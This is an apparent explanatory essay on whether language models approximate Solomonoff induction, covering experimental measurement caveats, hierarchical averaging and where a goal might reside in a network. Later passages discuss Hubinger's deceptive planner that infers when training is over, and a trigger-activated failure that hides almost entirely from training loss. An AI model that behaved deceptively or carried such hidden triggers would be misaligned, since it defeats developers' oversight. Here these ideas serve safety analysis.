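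The method used to read the models' probabilities also affected the results. Rescaling discarded the probability a model gave to anything other than the three digits, which was up to 83% for one model. The three models whose deficit levelled off also lost the most probability to rescaling. In a related measurement of how strongly the models favoured short programs, putting a space after each digit removed much of an apparent trend with model size in one family. The researchers therefore conclude that they have not established an effect of model size or of later training stages.

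The measurements count against a blanket claim that language models already have the guarantees of Solomonoff's mixture, but they provide much less evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. The largest model tested had 35 billion weights, and each model had to predict the next digit without writing out reasoning or running code. A system that can write and run a program could average over 177,591 simple rules exactly. Zenil and colleagues describe frontier systems such as Fable and Astra as hybrids that are no longer purely statistical, and say the results don't limit what a larger system built around a language model could do.

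### Two levels of averaging

A network that predicts like a mixture averages over explanations of its current input. Its weights contain only one procedure for computing this average, though training could have produced many others.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes an ideal learner that averages at both levels. Ordinary Solomonoff induction continues one sequence, with no separate stage for learning from a dataset. The paper adds a prior over universal machines, each with its own Solomonoff mixture. A training dataset shifts weight between the machines, and a new sequence then shifts weight between the programs on each machine. The learner's total excess error across the dataset is at most the complexity of whatever generated the dataset, so its average error per sequence approaches the minimum as the dataset grows.

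An ordinary network approximates only one of these averages:

| | Average over explanations of the input | Average over settings of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the hypotheses are | Sources that could have produced the prompt | Procedures that could fit the training data |
| What sets the prior | The share of each source in the training data | The distribution of starting weights |
| What changes the posterior | Each new symbol in the input | Each training example |
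| What a frozen network keeps | An approximation of the whole average | One procedure |

Bushnaq's error bound and the argument in *Proof idea* concern the right-hand column. The experiments with random programs concern the left-hand column, so success in them doesn't establish the bound for averaging over weights.

Genewein and colleagues also cite evidence that language models generalise differently, and often more broadly, from information in a prompt than from the same kind of information learned through fine-tuning. They explain that a prompt updates the posterior within the mixture the network has learned, while fine-tuning changes the mixture itself.

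### Where a goal would sit

Some goals belong to the explanations of the input. Suppose a language model reads the start of an email and gives a weight of 0.95 to the explanation that an honest accountant wrote it and 0.05 to the explanation that an embezzler did. Each possible author has goals, and the model's prediction for the next word is a weighted average of the predictions for the two. The embezzler can shift the probability of that word by at most 5 percentage points, and further evidence in the email can reduce the embezzler's weight.

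This limit applies to one prediction at a time. If the model writes the rest of the email itself, each word it produces becomes part of its input. As with any mixture of goal-programs, sampling word by word is equivalent to picking an author at random at the start, so about one email in twenty would be the embezzler's. A prompt can also raise that share, because for any source in the mixture, some prompt brings its weight close to one.

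A goal could instead be part of the procedure that uses the average. In Hubinger's model, for instance, a planner chooses the action with the highest expected value of some function U. An expected value is an average over hypotheses about the world, so this planner needs an internal mixture as much as an honest predictor does, but it has only one U. A deceptive planner with a more accurate mixture would be better at working out whether training was over, and it would still pursue the same goal. Evidence that a network averages well over explanations is therefore evidence that it forecasts well, but it doesn't show what the network uses its forecasts for.

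A developer could try to make the network average over possible goals. The network would train on thousands of games in which the reward is sometimes at the coin and sometimes at the end of the level, with the results of earlier levels in its input. To do well, it would have to treat both goals as possible and update on each result. When the coin moved, it could recover after one mistake, even with frozen weights. A frozen network can thus regain the mixture's ability to correct itself, as long as its training included changes of that kind.

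The original CoinRun training had no such variety. Both goals fit every level, and the derivation from log loss constrains a predictor only on sequences that training can produce. Two networks could therefore match the training mixture exactly and still make different predictions once the coin moves. Which network a developer gets depends on how training selects a single setting of the weights, not on any average over explanations of the input.

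Li and Teng's construction extends this problem to situations that occur only rarely in training. Suppose a network predicts perfectly until it sees a signal that appears in one training sequence out of 2^20, and then gives the correct symbol a probability of only 1% for 1,500 steps. Each of those steps adds about 6.6 bits of loss, so the episode raises the average loss per sequence by less than 0.01 bits. If the signal never appears in training, the training loss doesn't change at all. The network could compute an excellent average on every other input, and a developer who looked only at the loss would see almost no sign of the failure.

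The derivation also assumes that the developer trains the network to predict. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the network for its outputs, and the network can often maximize its reward by always choosing the action with the highest expected reward. Outputting a mixture's probabilities is then no longer optimal, though the network may still use a mixture internally to estimate each action's expected reward.

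Even a trustworthy internal average is hard to use for the kind of caution that Cohen and colleagues designed, because the network outputs only the average. A probability of 0.5 for heads could mean that every hypothesis considers the coin fair, or that half the weight is on an 80% coin and half on a 20% coin. One can distinguish these cases by adding a head to the input and running the network again. The output stays at 0.5 in the first case and rises to 0.68 in the second. This test can reveal disagreement among the hypotheses included in the average, but a learned procedure that ignores some possibility would give the same confident output both times.
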